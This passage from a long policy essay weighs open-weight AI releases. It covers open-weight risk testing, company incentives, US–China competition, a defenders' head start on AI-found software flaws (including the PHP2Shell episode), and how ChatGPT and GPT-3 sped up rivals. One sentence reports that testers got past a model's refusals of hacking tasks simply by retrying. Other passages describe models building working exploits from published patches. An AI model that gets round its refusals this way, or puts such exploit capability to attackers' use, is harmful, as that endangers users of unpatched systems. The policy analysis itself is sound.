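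Supporters of open weights sometimes overstate what Kapoor and colleagues found in their 2024 paper. Lambert's reading list describes it as showing that text models only very slightly increased the risks, but they concluded that the research was insufficient to tell for most kinds of misuse. Of the seven studies they examined, six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with the alternatives.

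The test also has a weakness when models improve in small steps. Suppose ten open models are released in turn, each slightly more useful to attackers than the last. Each could pass when compared with the one before, even if the tenth would fail badly when compared with the situation before the first release. An assessor can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed starting point. Kapoor and colleagues themselves name other limits: the test covers only known dangers, and it does not weigh a model's risks against its benefits, so it cannot settle on its own whether to publish.

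### The objection that weights cannot be recalled

The main objection to open weights is that a developer that misjudges the risk of publishing them cannot undo the mistake. The comparison with Linux does not resolve it. When volunteers find a flaw in open-source software, its maintainers publish a fix, and users install it because they want to be safe. But people who want a model's safeguards gone will keep the old copy once someone finds a way to remove them. The Centre for Future Generations makes this contrast and adds that removing the safeguards takes little effort.

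The open letter's signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights, but argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to find and repair weaknesses. They add that keeping a model closed does not make it safe, because thieves can steal it, customers can misuse it, and it can fail in ways that outsiders cannot see. If most of the world relies on a few closed models, each failure also affects more people.

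The argument that wide release helps defenders is persuasive for software, where a defender who finds a flaw can usually repair it. It is weaker where repairs take longer than attacks, and weaker still for harms such as altered sexual images, where having the model does not protect the victim. A closed developer can also give access only to defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But then the developer or a government decides who counts as a defender, and may leave out a small hospital or a foreign ministry.

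Anyone with the power to recall a dangerous copy of a model's weights could also recall a copy that a national service depended on. Many governments are trying to avoid that risk, and supporters of wide release see permanence as a large part of the value of open weights.

The 2026 risk framework suggests a middle course, in which scrutiny depends on how a model compares with the closed frontier. Models beyond the frontier would get the most intensive testing before release, along with outside audits and continuous monitoring afterwards. Developers would be fairly free to publish models that trail the frontier. The testing would still have to be right the first time, because published weights cannot be withdrawn if monitoring later reveals a problem.

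### Why companies publish weights

Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, describes the trade-off companies face in deciding whether to give away a model that was expensive to train. A company can sell access immediately if it keeps the model closed. If it publishes the model, outsiders will improve it for free, and the company can build those improvements into its own products.

In Habibi's economic model, a company looks at the best existing open model and decides whether to build a better one. If it builds one, it can publish the new model permanently or keep it closed for another period. A large lead over existing open models favours keeping it closed, because customers will pay for the difference. If the lead is small, the company loses less income by publishing.

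A company's incentive to publish also depends on its size. A company with few products of its own gains little from outsiders' improvements and needs the income from selling access. A company that owned most of the products that could use the technology would have so many resources of its own that outside help would add little. Companies between these extremes have the most reason to publish. Habibi puts even the technology giants in this middle group, because language models have so many uses that no company owns more than a modest share of them.

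Data on earlier releases fit the main prediction. For every 10 points a model scored above the best open model on a 100-point test, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish it. Big technology companies were about 20% more likely to publish than other businesses, other things being equal. Habibi also found that research activity rose after Meta released LLaMA, which suggests that the outside help is real. The figures on publishing are correlations, though, and a company with a strong model may keep it closed for other reasons, including safety.

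Alibaba is a good check on Habibi's theory because most of its history as a leading open-weight developer came after the paper. According to the Atlantic Council, Alibaba kept its flagship Max models closed from late 2025 while publishing smaller ones, then resumed publishing flagship weights in July 2026. Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) that the company launched Qwen4-Max in November without releasing the weights, and said it rivalled Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If Alibaba's claim was accurate, Qwen4-Max was ahead of the best open models, and the theory would predict that Alibaba would keep it closed.

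The July release also fits the economic model, because Moonshot had just launched Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights, which left Alibaba with a smaller lead to charge for. Politics is another possible explanation, since Alibaba's decision came only days after President Xi Jinping praised open-source AI in a speech in Shanghai. The economic model leaves out governments, and the timing cannot show which influence mattered more.

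Meta's behaviour has become harder to predict. By May 2026 it had stopped publishing the weights of its newest models, according to daily.dev. Yet its open-weight models now include Muse Spark Open and Muse Glimmer, which is small enough for a personal device. Takshashila Institution found in August that Meta's open models trailed Chinese ones. Under Habibi's theory, one would expect Meta to publish models that trail and hold back newer ones. Other American companies do much the same. The ATOM Project, Lambert's campaign for American open models, noted in November 2025 that many American labs published smaller models than Chinese labs did, with stricter licences.

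The change at Meta matters for the countries that built on Llama. They can keep the versions they have, but Zuckerberg's essay never obliged Meta to give them the next one. The prospect that supply will shrink gave CNAS the title of an October 2026 piece, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*

### Staying ahead by releasing fast

David Sacks, an investor and White House technology adviser, wants fast releases for a different reason, competition with China. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, he warned that the United States could lose the AI race. Kimi K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of writing code for websites, at a lower cost. Sacks blamed bans on new data centres and the push for federal approval of models before release. In a post quoted by Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he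 argued that other countries would not follow American rules, so the United States would only be slowing itself down.

Approval rules slow only the companies that have to obey them. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block any frontier model that failed independent safety tests, but an American agency could not have blocked Kimi K3. Delays can also reduce funding for the next model. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios in June that government-controlled releases were "hugely bearish" for investors. Sacks accepts some safeguards if they are "targeted", but he thinks companies impose too many on themselves. Fortune (2026) quotes him calling American models "woke" and "lobotomized".

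Kimi K3 is weak evidence that American rules helped Moonshot catch up. The government had held back American models for only a few weeks when Moonshot launched the model, too short a time to explain how the company came so close. Moonshot did most of its catching up while American companies could release whatever they liked, and each release gave it a new model to test and learn from. Strict approval rules might still cause the United States to lose its lead in future, but Kimi K3 does not show that fast releases would preserve it.

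Sacks and the people who fear a race agree that competition speeds up AI development. Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, told Axios that labs had been on a "very rapid treadmill", constantly overtaking one another, and that this pressure had helped drive progress. People who fear a race see the same pressure as a danger. Bostrom wanted a developer to have a long lead so that it could use some of that time for safety, but a country that has to keep releasing as fast as it can to stay in front has no time to spare.

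Staying ahead can also mean having the models that most people use, even if a rival has the most capable one. The open letter and Brookings both take this view. Brookings calls policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest potential threat to the country's lead. Hedlin extends this view to safety, arguing that if the United States does not develop safer open-weight models, the world will build on Chinese ones.

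Sacks has moved in this direction. In August 2026 he praised Tenet, a legal model from the American start-up Harvey, as proof of what companies can build on open systems, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Says Restricting Open Models Won’t Stop China* (2026). Harvey had built Tenet on Kimi K3, the model whose release alarmed Sacks in July. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that if open models and fast followers remain competitive, many countries may have less at stake in who reaches the frontier first.

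## The view that spread cannot be stopped, only prepared for

Some people argue that cheap, unsupervised models will before long be able to do whatever a frontier model can do today. They think it matters less than either side supposes whether companies hold models back, as people who fear a race want, or publish them, as supporters of wide release want. In their view, companies and governments should concentrate on using the time before then to prepare.

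### Why a dangerous ability gets cheaper

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member who co-wrote CSET's paper on costly signals, is the best-known advocate of this view. In her essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she responds to a proposal to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding weights and building in safeguards. Toner agrees that future models could help people attack a power grid or make a bioweapon, and that some people would try, but she doubts that anyone could keep such models from them for more than a few years.

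Toner's reason is that the price of a given ability falls quickly once someone has achieved it, even though each new best model costs more to train than its predecessors. She writes that a task often moves from a world-class cluster to a high-end gaming chip in a couple of years. A government can track who is building the most powerful systems by watching a few enormous computing clusters. But to stop novices from getting help with smallpox, it has to control one fixed level of ability, which smaller and cheaper machines can reach each year.

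Nuclear weapons are the usual example of successful control, but they depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that even with this physical bottleneck, enforcement took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

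*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) reaches a similar conclusion. Most plans for managing advanced AI try to change what models can do or who can use them. Adaptation means assuming that a capability will spread and changing the rest of society so that it does less harm. The paper presents adaptation as a complement to restrictions, which become less feasible on their own as development gets cheaper.

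Toner also wants some restrictions. She approves of keeping new models closed for months or years before equivalents become freely available, because the delay gives defenders time. She thinks export controls on chips could limit how many players reach the frontier. She does not expect adaptation to work nearly as well against AI systems that escape human control.

### What has to happen in the window

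Toner calls the lag between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) applies the same idea to hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which describes a window for defenders who can use the best closed models. Trained refusals in a downloadable model do little to prolong this window. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

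Defenders have to get through four steps before the window closes:

1. Detection: someone tests the closed model and notices what it can do.
2. Warning: the developer tells the people who can act, ideally without helping attackers.
3. Building defences: engineers write a patch, for example, or scientists develop a vaccine.
4. Installation: the defence reaches the computers or people that need it.

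A delay at any step leaves less time for the rest. For hacking, all four steps have to fit within the four to seven months that AISI estimates. Toner suggests gaining time at the start by forecasting dangerous abilities, for example with trials that measure how much a model helps people with biological weapons.

### Early access to Mythos Preview

The main way to use the window is to give defenders a model that is withheld from the public. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which it feared would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune.

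*Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's web page for the programme, names 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

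Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

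Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes one bug that fuzzers had missed for years. It also explains that some of the 271 flaws Mozilla fixed would not let an attacker take over the browser unless combined with others. Mozilla attributes the results to both the AI models and its own improved techniques for directing them.

Anthropic separately used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The figures below come from its update and from a count on its public dashboard, which Coopersmith (2026) quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

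| Open-source flaws, 22 May 2026 | All severities | High or critical |
|---|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 23,019 | 6,202 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 530 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 75 |

Reviewers, mainly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were high or critical.

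The number of patches is small partly because maintainers normally get 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone publishes it, and partly because many maintainers were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies repairing their own code moved faster and used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Mythos Preview had made finding flaws much faster, but volunteers still had to write and check most of the open-source repairs.

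On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, which brought the total to roughly 200. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the best tools, and expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The 200 protect many people outside their own organisations, because a repair to Windows or Linux reaches everyone who installs it, but those repairs don't fix a hospital's own old software.

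Some observers suspected that the launch of Mythos Preview was a publicity stunt. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares it to OpenAI's 2019 launch of GPT-2, when the company promoted fears about the model while withholding it. The flaws that Mozilla and others repaired are good evidence that Mythos Preview's abilities were real, even if the launch also helped Anthropic's reputation.

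Z.ai tried a much shorter version in August with GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, beating Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but it trailed both at turning flaws into attacks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai gave selected security partners access and delayed releasing the weights by two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary delay with the lasting registration rules that OpenAI and Anthropic apply to their best hacking models. Maintainers needed about two weeks to patch a single serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and users then still had to install the patch.

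A software developer who writes as jyn says that Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, have done a lot of good, but that anyone with some savings can now run a smaller version of GLM-5.3 day and night.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The clearest test of the window came from PHP, a programming language used on the servers of about 70% of websites. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found a flaw in August 2026 while auditing PHP's code with GPT-5.6 Sol, in a project OpenAI paid for. Weeks later, Google's Wiz team independently found the same flaw using OpenAI's and Google's models. Two flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let a stranger run commands on almost any server that used PHP.

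The researchers told the PHP Foundation, which worked privately with the largest web hosts so that they could patch their servers before the public release on 21 October. Word leaked early, and in the two days before the release, British and EU cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline. Websites went offline before they had a patch to install.

Some attackers started even earlier. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first attempts to 17 October. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concluded that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement and millions by the next day.

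Most of these attempts seem to have failed. German, Dutch and Japanese officials had seen none succeed by 22 October (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). Six days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network connected to the US government.

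Whittaker gives the private patching much of the credit for preventing mass break-ins. Hunt (2026), in *Weekly Update 527*, is sceptical because a huge number of neglected sites also survived. Hunt's comparison is a good one, because if sites that nobody maintains escaped too, the difficulty of the attack probably mattered more than the response. Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, had indeed expected attackers to move faster. Still, some neglected sites may have been safe because their hosting companies had patched the servers. In December, when Irei (2026) wrote *PHP2Shell postmortem*, security specialists were still arguing about whether they had overreacted.

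OpenAI described the episode as a "Defender's Window", in which AI finds flaws before criminals do. Calif, however, used only generally available models and said that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. The defenders' advantage was that OpenAI had paid experts to look. Wiz's discovery only weeks later suggests a capable attacker could have found the flaws in the same period.

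The maintainers had also missed an earlier chance to fix the bugs. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reported that researchers had found them in 2024, but the maintainers left them alone because nobody could turn them into an attack. Other old projects presumably also have known bugs that people once judged harmless. Whittaker reports that the PHP Foundation is receiving more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same.

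### Repairs that show attackers where to look

Publishing a patch can help attackers, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) tells maintainers not to put a fix in public code before users can install it, because a public change labelled as a security repair "is the disclosure" of the flaw.

Turning a patch into an attack used to require expertise that few people had. In a study from June 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 Firefox patches, and the model built eight working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). It built another eight from 21 patches for the core of Windows. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the slowest Windows exploit took about 5.7 hours. Many companies take far longer to install a patch, because they first test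 that it won't crash their systems and then schedule downtime.

On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model could do similar work. Its researchers gave GLM-5.3 Firefox fixes that were already in the browser's public code but had not yet reached users. The model produced working "one-click" exploits for six releases of Firefox, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Such exploits need just one click from the victim.

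Even careful users could not have protected themselves by updating, because the update did not exist yet. An ordinary criminal could also afford the price. Mythos Preview went to its first partners in April, and Z.ai had scheduled the release of GLM-5.3's weights for late August. The Anthropic and Epoch AI studies differ too much to show that the models are equally good, but on this task the first partners' head start lasted no more than about five months.

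A strategy of finding and fixing as many flaws as possible can temporarily help attackers, because each published fix exposes people who have not yet installed it. Mozilla can shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it, but that does little for a factory or water company that can shut down its systems to install fixes only a few times a year.

### Where defence is slow

Biology is a harder case. Mozilla can update people's browsers overnight, but scientists have to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine, and then people have to agree to take it. Early access to a strong model might speed up development, but it would help much less with the other steps.

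The window's length is also uncertain. AISI warns that its measurements apply only to hacking. Toner thought the window had already opened for models that help novices create known pathogens. When OpenAI launched its Deep Research tool, it had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices do this.

Toner proposes defences that work against many diseases, so that they can be built before a particular threat appears. She suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and developing broad-spectrum antivirals, though she describes these ideas as a non-expert's sketch. The argument for preparation holds in biology if governments start such projects years ahead, but not if they wait for a dangerous model and hope to finish within a few months.

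Each month of delay is also more valuable when defences are slow to build. Someone who accepts Toner's view could therefore support publishing the weights of a model good at finding software flaws but want much longer restrictions on one good at designing biological viruses. Toner concedes that the time to prepare may be too short even if it is used well. If several new threats arrive together during a period of economic and political turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances."

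## Whether public releases made rivals start or speed up

Defenders have less time to prepare if each release makes the next powerful model arrive sooner. Within four months of ChatGPT's launch, Google, Baidu and Anthropic had all shown their own chatbots to the public. The timing alone does not establish that ChatGPT caused this, because all three companies were already building language models and might have launched chatbots at about the same time anyway.

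Judging what a release caused requires knowing what rivals had already begun, what they changed afterwards and what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe the last, so the evidence consists of dates, leaked documents, executives' recollections and estimates. The evidence is strong that releases led to new developers and products appearing sooner, and fairly good that they attracted money. The evidence that they made the state of the art advance much faster is weaker and consists mostly of informed guesses.

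### GPT-2 and its copies

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published a paper and the weights of the smallest of four versions. That version had 124 million weights, while the largest had about 1.5 billion. As Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI worried that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or fill social media with abuse. OpenAI held back the largest version until November, so outsiders who wanted it sooner had to build it themselves.

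OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported in August that the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. The best-documented copy came from Brown University, where two master's students with no experience of language modelling did most of the work. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they adapted the code for Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, to match GPT-2's training. OpenAI had not published its training text, so they collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in well-rated posts. They tried to reach OpenAI's researchers for details but failed. Google donated the computing, which was worth about $50,000 at cloud prices. On most tests, the copy predicted text about as well as the original.

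The Brown team set out to copy GPT-2 because OpenAI had withheld it. They published the weights to show that withholding the model offered little protection, and they also thought researchers needed such a model to detect machine-written text.

It is less clear whether GPT-2 sped up work at the largest laboratories. Google had already published its own influential language model, BERT, in 2018. By August 2019 Nvidia had trained a version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion weights, more than five times as many as OpenAI's largest version. Nvidia borrowed the design, but it must already have had the chips and engineers to train such a model within six months of GPT-2's announcement.

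OpenAI's staged release also made some other developers more cautious for a while. Grover's developers and the company Hugging Face kept their larger models private. The start-up AI21 Labs did the same out of respect for OpenAI's concerns, although it did not share them. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later co-founded EleutherAI, planned to publish a copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In August, OpenAI said that nobody had yet published a full-size model, but the Brown students did so soon afterwards. By November, OpenAI accepted that secrecy was no longer workable because it had already described the model and released smaller versions.

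### GPT-3 and the proof that size mattered

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as the largest GPT-2. OpenAI never published those weights. Ben Cottier's nine case studies for Rethink Priorities, one of them on GPT-3, are the most careful attempt to trace what followed. Cottier classed seven of the nine models as "GPT-3-like", meaning roughly that they had a similar design and purpose and were at least as capable. The other two were clearly weaker.

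DeepMind, Google's sister company, was the first to overtake OpenAI. It finished training a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, but didn't announce it for another year. People who wanted to download a model as good as GPT-3 had to wait 23 months, until Meta offered OPT-175B to approved researchers in May 2022. Cottier considered OPT-175B equal to GPT-3 because its accuracy was only about 2% lower on average across 14 tests. He later doubted this because users found OPT-175B much worse in practice, so the real wait may have been longer.

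By then, training such a model had become much cheaper. Cottier thought each range in this table was 90% likely to contain the true figure.

| | GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including trial and error | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
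| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Part of the fall in the cost of matching GPT-3 came from better chips, since those Meta used could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. Chips would have improved even if OpenAI had published nothing, so we can't attribute this saving to GPT-3. Published research and free software also helped. A more efficient training recipe that DeepMind published in 2022 could have cut the cost by roughly another two-thirds.

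Computing was still the main obstacle, costing about 16 times as much as salaries in Cottier's model of an average project. Information was easier to get. OpenAI's paper disclosed its training settings, which Cottier thinks saved an imitator about 8% of the computing.

EleutherAI used those settings, and a cloud company lent it chips for free, but it stopped at a model with 20 billion weights, about a ninth of GPT-3's size. Cottier attributes this to a shortage of chips. A member of EleutherAI has said that the group stopped there partly to avoid racing. Both explanations may be true, although a shortage of chips would have made it easier to decide not to race.

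Google and DeepMind had plenty of chips, engineers and data, but according to Cottier, they had not realised how useful a very large text predictor would be, or how reliably such models improve as they grow. Once they knew about GPT-3, they built Gopher, Chinchilla and PaLM. He therefore ranks publicity first among the factors that sped up development.

Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 brought DeepMind's and Google's work on larger models forward by six months, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. He started by estimating how early GPT-3 had arrived, and combined three answers:

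| Way of judging when a model like GPT-3 was due | How early GPT-3 was | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The average growth in training compute before GPT-3 | 25 months | 30% |
| The same trend, allowing for models that are normally well above average | 2 months | 50% |
| The opinion of a researcher who had trained large language models | 12 months | 20% |

The weighted average is about 11 months. Cottier lowered it to six months because a former Google engineer had found GPT-3 impressive but not surprising, and because leading labs had been growing more interested in such models since 2018.

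Other evidence also suggests that GPT-3 sped rivals up by some months. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, told Cottier that DeepMind was already scaling up its language models when GPT-3 appeared, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". The next developer to announce a GPT-3-like model was the South Korean company Naver, a year later. Building one takes less than a year, so many of the projects that followed probably began after GPT-3's publication.

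Cottier also estimates that, without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have taken six months to discover either GPT-3's abilities or the research on scale behind it, again with a range of 1 to 18 months. He based this figure on the same estimate as the first one, so it isn't independent support for it. He says that many of his conclusions come from argument and intuition more than from hard evidence.

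He also could not tell which part of the release had mattered. OpenAI wrote its GPT-3 paper in a deliberately dull style, and few people searched for the model in the first six weeks. Searches rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when early users of OpenAI's API posted demonstrations on Twitter, including working computer code. Letting people try a model may therefore create more excitement than publishing the research, even though rivals can learn more from the research.

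### What Google and Baidu did after ChatGPT

ChatGPT gave millions of people access to a similar kind of model. Google already had an internal chatbot, which had become famous when a Google engineer concluded that it was sentient. According to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2025 that the chatbot still had many problems when ChatGPT came out. He said Google would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line".

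Grant and Metz, drawing on a memo and a recording obtained by The New York Times, reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended the work of numerous groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google moved staff from research, trust and safety, and other departments to help develop and release AI products before a conference in May 2023. Someone in management reportedly declared a "code red". Pichai denied using the phrase himself but did not deny that someone had declared a code red (Fortune, 2023).

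Microsoft added to the pressure by building OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing. According to Fortune, Samsung then considered replacing Google with Bing as the default on its phones, under a contract worth $3 billion a year.

Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. If Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is right, ChatGPT brought that launch forward by months rather than years. Pichai has an interest in saying so, because it makes Google look less far behind, but Google did have an earlier chatbot. Google's subsequent decisions to start its Gemini models and merge its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, may have mattered more than the launch date.

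Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, had also been developing language models, called Ernie, for years. One of them, Ernie 3.0 Titan, was already GPT-3-like by Cottier's definition. Jeff Ding, who studies Chinese AI at George Washington University, saw the chatbot Ernie Bot as the expected next step in that work, according to The China Project's *Baidu launches Ernie Bot amid ChatGPT hype*.

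Foreign launches influenced Baidu's timetable. In February 2023, Baidu told Global Times that it might start testing earlier "to keep up with Google and Microsoft's pace" (*Baidu plans to launch ChatGPT-style bot ERNIE in March*, 2023). It unveiled Ernie Bot on 16 March. The presentation disappointed investors, who cut the company's value by $3 billion (Taylor, 2023, *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut*).

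The case that ChatGPT made rivals start earlier is stronger for companies founded after its launch. Moonshot, Mistral, DeepSeek and Elon Musk's xAI all began within eight months of it. Some of their founders would probably have started AI companies eventually. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought thousands of AI chips before ChatGPT appeared, and two of Mistral's founders had worked on language models at Meta. But it seems unlikely that so many would have started in the same few months without ChatGPT.

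### Where the money went

Investors reacted within weeks. When Baidu confirmed its plans for Ernie Bot on 7 February 2023, its shares rose 15.3% in Hong Kong and other Chinese AI companies' shares also rose, according to Reuters' *Baidu to finish testing ChatGPT-style project 'Ernie Bot' in March; stocks rally* (2023). A higher share price makes it easier for a company to raise money, and managers can see from it what investors want, though it doesn't directly pay for chips.

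Start-ups building AI that generates text, images and other content received about $25 billion of private investment in 2023, nearly eight times as much as in 2022, according to Stanford University's AI Index. Over the same period, private investment in AI of all kinds fell from about $103 billion to $96 billion. Investors seem at first to have moved money into language models and similar systems from other kinds of AI, rather than increasing the total. These figures leave out what large companies such as Google spent internally.

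Some of the money was also under discussion before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and newspapers reported in October 2022 that the two companies were discussing another large investment, which Microsoft announced in January 2023. ChatGPT's release may have increased the sum or hastened the agreement.

### How LLaMA's weights got out

Meta had also been building language models before ChatGPT, including OPT-175B. In February 2023 it offered approved researchers the weights of LLaMA, in sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them.

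LLaMA was much smaller than BLOOM, which people could already download, but Meta had trained it on far more text for its size. A version that fitted on a single chip beat GPT-3 on most tests. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smallest version on laptops. Researchers at Stanford University turned that version into Alpaca, which followed instructions, for less than $600.

Some of this would have happened without the leak, since approved researchers already had the weights. In July 2023 Meta published a successor, Llama 2, under a licence that let most companies use it. If Meta would have published Llama 2 anyway, the leak brought wide use forward by four to five months. The effect was larger if excitement over the leaked model helped persuade Meta to publish it.

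Habibi's finding that research activity rose after LLaMA's release supports the idea that free weights draw more people into the field. Free weights probably helped the leading labs much less. Cottier judged that published GPT-3-like models had not much helped top developers, who by then had better models. They still had better models in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4.

### Weeks or months at the frontier

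Soon after ChatGPT's launch, two people who worried about AI risk tried to estimate how much it had sped up progress. One was Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on people's preferences that the company later used for ChatGPT. His *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, from January 2023, defended that work against the charge that it had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems sooner.

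Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on Christiano's post. Habryka thought ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI progress as about $10 billion of extra investment, by leading Google and Microsoft to compete with each other and raising OpenAI's value.

Christiano replied that the money shouldn't be counted as if it would never have arrived without ChatGPT. He argued that people had underestimated language models and that something would soon have corrected them, probably GPT-4's release if nothing else did. He thought it made more sense to ask how much money ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

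Habryka then explained the $10 billion figure. He guessed that the world would invest $200–500 billion in AI in 2023, including spending inside large companies. The total might vary by half from year to year, and he attributed half of that variation, or $50–125 billion, to the success of particular products. The $10 billion was 8–20% of that amount, which seemed to him a reasonable share for the most successful AI product yet.

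Christiano had objected that if every important event got this much credit, the total credit would far exceed the variation to be explained, but he withdrew the objection. The squares of independent influences add up, so a hundred influences of $10 billion each would make the total vary by only about $100 billion.

Christiano also accepted that ChatGPT might have increased investment by $10 billion once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment, because under that definition $10 billion was an increase of only 2–5%. They still disagreed about how much sooner this would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Christiano estimated one to four weeks and Habryka eight to sixteen. Habryka's was higher partly because he thought the extra money would go more directly into AGI research than most AI spending does, and partly because he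 saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much fiercer.

Cottier's estimate of six months for GPT-3 is consistent with these figures because it concerns the language models of two companies, not the arrival of AGI. A rival can launch a chatbot months earlier without advancing the frontier if a better model already exists elsewhere.

Christiano and Habryka argued largely about whether someone else would soon have done the same thing. Christiano thought other training methods would have produced a similar chatbot. Habryka pointed out that in the years since GPT-3, the only capabilities-focused lab to set up its own training on human feedback was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. DeepMind is a partial counterexample because it described Sparrow, a chatbot trained this way, in September 2022, though Irving, another former colleague of Christiano's, helped lead that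 work.

Google had an unreleased chatbot and Anthropic had held back Claude, which supports Christiano's narrower point that a good public chatbot was coming. At least three companies were close to a usable product, so without ChatGPT, another chatbot would probably have been released within months. But the next company might have launched more quietly, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3's paper, and attracted fewer competitors.

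Both estimates may also leave something out. Income from a popular product can pay for the next model and help its developer hire, so the effects of an early release can build on one another. In the other direction, Christiano's post argues that if investors had discovered later how good language models were, they might have spent faster to catch up. Progress would then have been more abrupt, which would cancel part of any delay.

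Neither man could measure these effects, and both wrote before most of the investment arrived. Their estimates are useful mainly as a check on larger claims. Even Habryka, the more worried of the two, did not think ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by as much as a year.

Habryka worried most about the growing number of developers. Christiano also guessed that new entrants probably mattered more than the effect on timelines. Habryka expected regulation to be much harder once Google and Microsoft were both committed to the technology. Another commenter replied that large companies sometimes welcome rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow, and that a sudden wave of AI products might make the public more willing to support regulation.

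### Releases that made OpenAI react

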